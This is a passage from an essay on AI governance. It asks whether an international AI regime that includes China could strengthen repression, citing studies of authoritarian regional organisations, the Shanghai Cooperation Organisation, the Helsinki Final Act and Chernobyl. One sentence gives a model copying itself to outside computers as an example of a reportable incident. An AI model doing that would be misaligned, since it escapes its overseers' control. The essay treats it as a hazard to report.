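The most direct evidence that membership can strengthen repressive governments comes from the statistical part of the same study. Cottiero and Haggard followed 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries from 1951 to 2010. For each country in each year, they calculated the average level of democracy among its fellow members across the regional organisations it belonged to. They then measured how the country's own democracy score changed over the next one, three and five years. They controlled for income, growth, oil, military rule and the Cold War, and tried to correct for the likelihood that committed autocrats seek each other out.

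In one study, governments with more authoritarian partners became less democratic. When a government's partners were one standard deviation more authoritarian (1.87 points on a ten-point scale), its own democracy score was 0.07 points lower after one year than it would otherwise have been, 0.18 lower after three years and 0.31 lower after five. The study found no such link among democracies, or when it counted only the least authoritarian organisation each country belonged to. The link also did not hold up when the study gave richer members more weight.

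The effect is small, and no statistical correction can fully rule out the possibility that rulers planning a crackdown chose like-minded partners. Countries that shared more organisations with Russia became less democratic, but surprisingly, those that shared more with China became more democratic. Cottiero and Haggard included these shared memberships only as controls, so the results are poor evidence that China spreads democracy. They also don't support the idea that belonging to the same organisations as China does harm in itself.

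The activities of the 29 organisations help explain the main result. Twenty-four have agreements on police cooperation, 19 give members financial support, and 12 have intervened militarily in a member state. During the 2011 protests in Bahrain, the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of monarchies, sent a force led by Saudi troops. It also promised Bahrain and Oman $10 billion each over ten years. Bahrain's democracy score fell markedly afterwards.

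*Authoritarian International Law?* (Ginsburg 2020) shows how treaties can also strengthen repressive governments. Ginsburg divides international law into rules that promote democracy, rules that are neutral between forms of government, and rules meant to extend authoritarian rule. The clearest examples of the last kind come from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. Its members must act together against terrorism, separatism and extremism, and its later conventions define these to include ideology as well as acts. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, Kyrgyzstan detained the organisers of a protest against China, while Kazakhstan and Russia handed over suspects and dissidents who had fled.

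Critics doubt that the line between democratic and authoritarian law is so clear. In *Limits of Authoritarian International Law*, the lawyer Chibli Mallat objects that liberal international law condemns much the same evils as authoritarian law does. Hurd (2020), in *Legal Games*, adds that both kinds of government use law to pursue their own goals. Democracies have also stretched the word "terrorist". This is a reason to judge each rule by what it lets governments do, whoever proposed it.

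Authoritarian governments also make many agreements unrelated to repression. In Ginsburg's data on about 9,000 bilateral treaties, an authoritarian state was more than ten times as likely to sign a treaty with a democracy as with another authoritarian state. Secrecy may exaggerate the difference, since China deposited no treaties with the UN until 1985.

The evidence therefore concerns organisations of autocrats, mostly those dealing with security or politics, since Cottiero and Haggard left out narrow technical bodies. An AI regime that included the United States, Japan and the European Union would give China more democratic partners than it has in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Excluding China would give it a reason to rely more on organisations where it sits with other autocracies, which is a drawback for anyone worried about autocrats protecting one another.

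### Kant's hope that peace allows reform

Kant believed that a despotic state could turn itself into a republic. According to Kleingeld, he expected the self-interest of rulers and their peoples to drive this change if good will did not. The Gulf monarchies' help for Bahrain weakened the ruler's motive to reform, because a ruler who can call on his neighbours' money and soldiers needs less support from his own subjects.

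But Kant's league would not send troops to protect rulers from their own people, since its members stay out of one another's internal disputes. The Bahrain case therefore shows the danger of a league that does send them, but it is weak evidence about a league that only keeps the peace between states.

Governments can also misuse the rule against interference. In November 2019, leaders of Cambodia's banned opposition tried to travel home to protest. Ginsburg reports that Thailand and Malaysia invoked the non-interference principle of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to stop them. Kant's rule would not have required the two countries to do this, because it forbids only forcible interference, and letting a traveller pass is not force.

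Membership has sometimes helped reform. Cottiero and Haggard cite several earlier studies, including work by Jon Pevehouse, which found that regional organisations can improve members' prospects for democracy and human rights. Some of these organisations demand reform before entry. In 1997 the European Union left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks because of its government's authoritarian conduct. Slovak voters replaced that government the next year, and the country joined in 2004. This is good evidence for keeping a state out until it reforms, but the result depended on voters wanting membership and having elections in which they could choose it. China has no such elections, and access to chips is a smaller benefit than joining the European Union.

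The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a better precedent for a regime that includes China. The Soviet Union signed it with 34 other states, largely to win acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, and also promised to respect human rights. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor that promise, and a similar movement, Charter 77, followed in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet government sent the Moscow group's founder, Yuri Orlov, to a labour camp. The agreement gave dissidents a text to quote and attention abroad, but it could not protect them, and major reforms came only under Gorbachev a decade later.

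Kant's hope is therefore plausible, but peace does not automatically lead to reform. A government that feels less threatened from abroad may loosen its control at home, or it may not. The authoritarian rulers Ginsburg describes often hold elections, but they use them to learn what the public thinks and to extend their time in office. The case for admitting China should not rest on the expectation that membership will make it a republic.

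### What a member might gain from AI cooperation

AI already helps governments repress their people. Tallberg and colleagues note that governments use it for mass surveillance, as well as to assess welfare claims and detect fraud. The economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases helped suppress later unrest.

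How much an AI regime would strengthen a repressive government depends on what the regime shares. Ginsburg expects authoritarian rulers to prefer benefits that they can give to supporters and withhold from opponents. They could do this with chips and access to powerful models, but not with protection from an AI that nobody controls, which would cover everyone. A regime that mainly limits dangers therefore gives a repressive member less to misuse than one that mainly distributes technology, but many poorer countries would join for the technology.

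Safety research is hard to restrict to good uses. A method that stops a model from explaining how to make a virus can also stop it from discussing a massacre, and one that makes AI follow its operator's instructions more reliably also works for a secret police force. But companies and universities already publish much of this research, and withholding the rest from China could leave everyone in more danger. Members could start by sharing accident reports and tests for dangerous capabilities, which are of little use to a censor.

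The case for sharing models is weaker. A frontier model could translate and summarise millions of intercepted messages, including those in minority languages that few police officers read. China would gain little, because it already has strong models, but a small dictatorship might gain a lot. Members could offer access for particular purposes, such as medicine, while the provider keeps the model on its servers and can cut users off. This would only slow a determined government down, since it could download an open model.

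Governments could also use verification for surveillance. If inspectors recorded every customer of a data centre and what each one computed, a government with access to the records could find the servers of an independent newspaper. The regime should collect such details only about training runs large enough to be dangerous, which would exclude newspapers because none trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations. However, lowering the cap as inspections improve would bring more ordinary users into the records.

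Police cooperation carries the greatest risk for individuals. Interpol's constitution forbids it to act in political cases, yet in July 2021 Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on an Interpol notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice within weeks, but Morocco held him until February 2025. In *How Authoritarians Use International Law* (2020), Ginsburg lists claiming jurisdiction over critics abroad as one of autocrats' strategies. An AI regime should therefore define a reportable incident by its physical or technical effects, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and never by terms like "extremism" or "social stability". It should also not require members to hand anyone over.

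Members might try to widen these definitions later. *Illiberal Regimes and International Organizations* (Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues, 2024) argues that the influence of illiberal governments depends on an organisation's mix of members and how it makes decisions. The regime could require a very large majority to extend its mandate, so that neither a bloc of autocracies nor a temporary alliance of frightened governments could do it alone. That would also make it harder to respond to new dangers, which is a drawback with a technology that changes so quickly.

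### People under these governments are in danger too

The people a repressive government rules may also be the first victims of its mistakes. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. On 1 May the authorities still held the usual parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the Soviet Union signed it.

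Officials in a closed state could hide an AI accident from the people in most danger. A duty to notify other governments would help those people if the news then reached them, so the federation should publish incident reports wherever it safely can. Citizens of a democracy can press their government to be careful by voting, suing or protesting. People in China have much less power to do this, so an international limit on AI may be the best protection they can get.

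Kant's test of whether a whole people could have agreed to a law is useful here because it does not require a vote. The people of almost any country could agree to a rule against their rulers building an AI nobody can control, but not to a scheme that helped those rulers hunt down critics. A single agreement could contain both, so the limits on sharing matter as much as who signs.

A cap on frontier training would also limit the tools rulers could later use against their subjects. Today a dictator depends on soldiers and police who may refuse his orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but key units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed. Machines that did the same work might never refuse. If a cap prevented or delayed such machines, it would preserve one of the ways people living under a despot can hope to be rid of him. It would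 not remove the cameras and facial-recognition systems his police already use.
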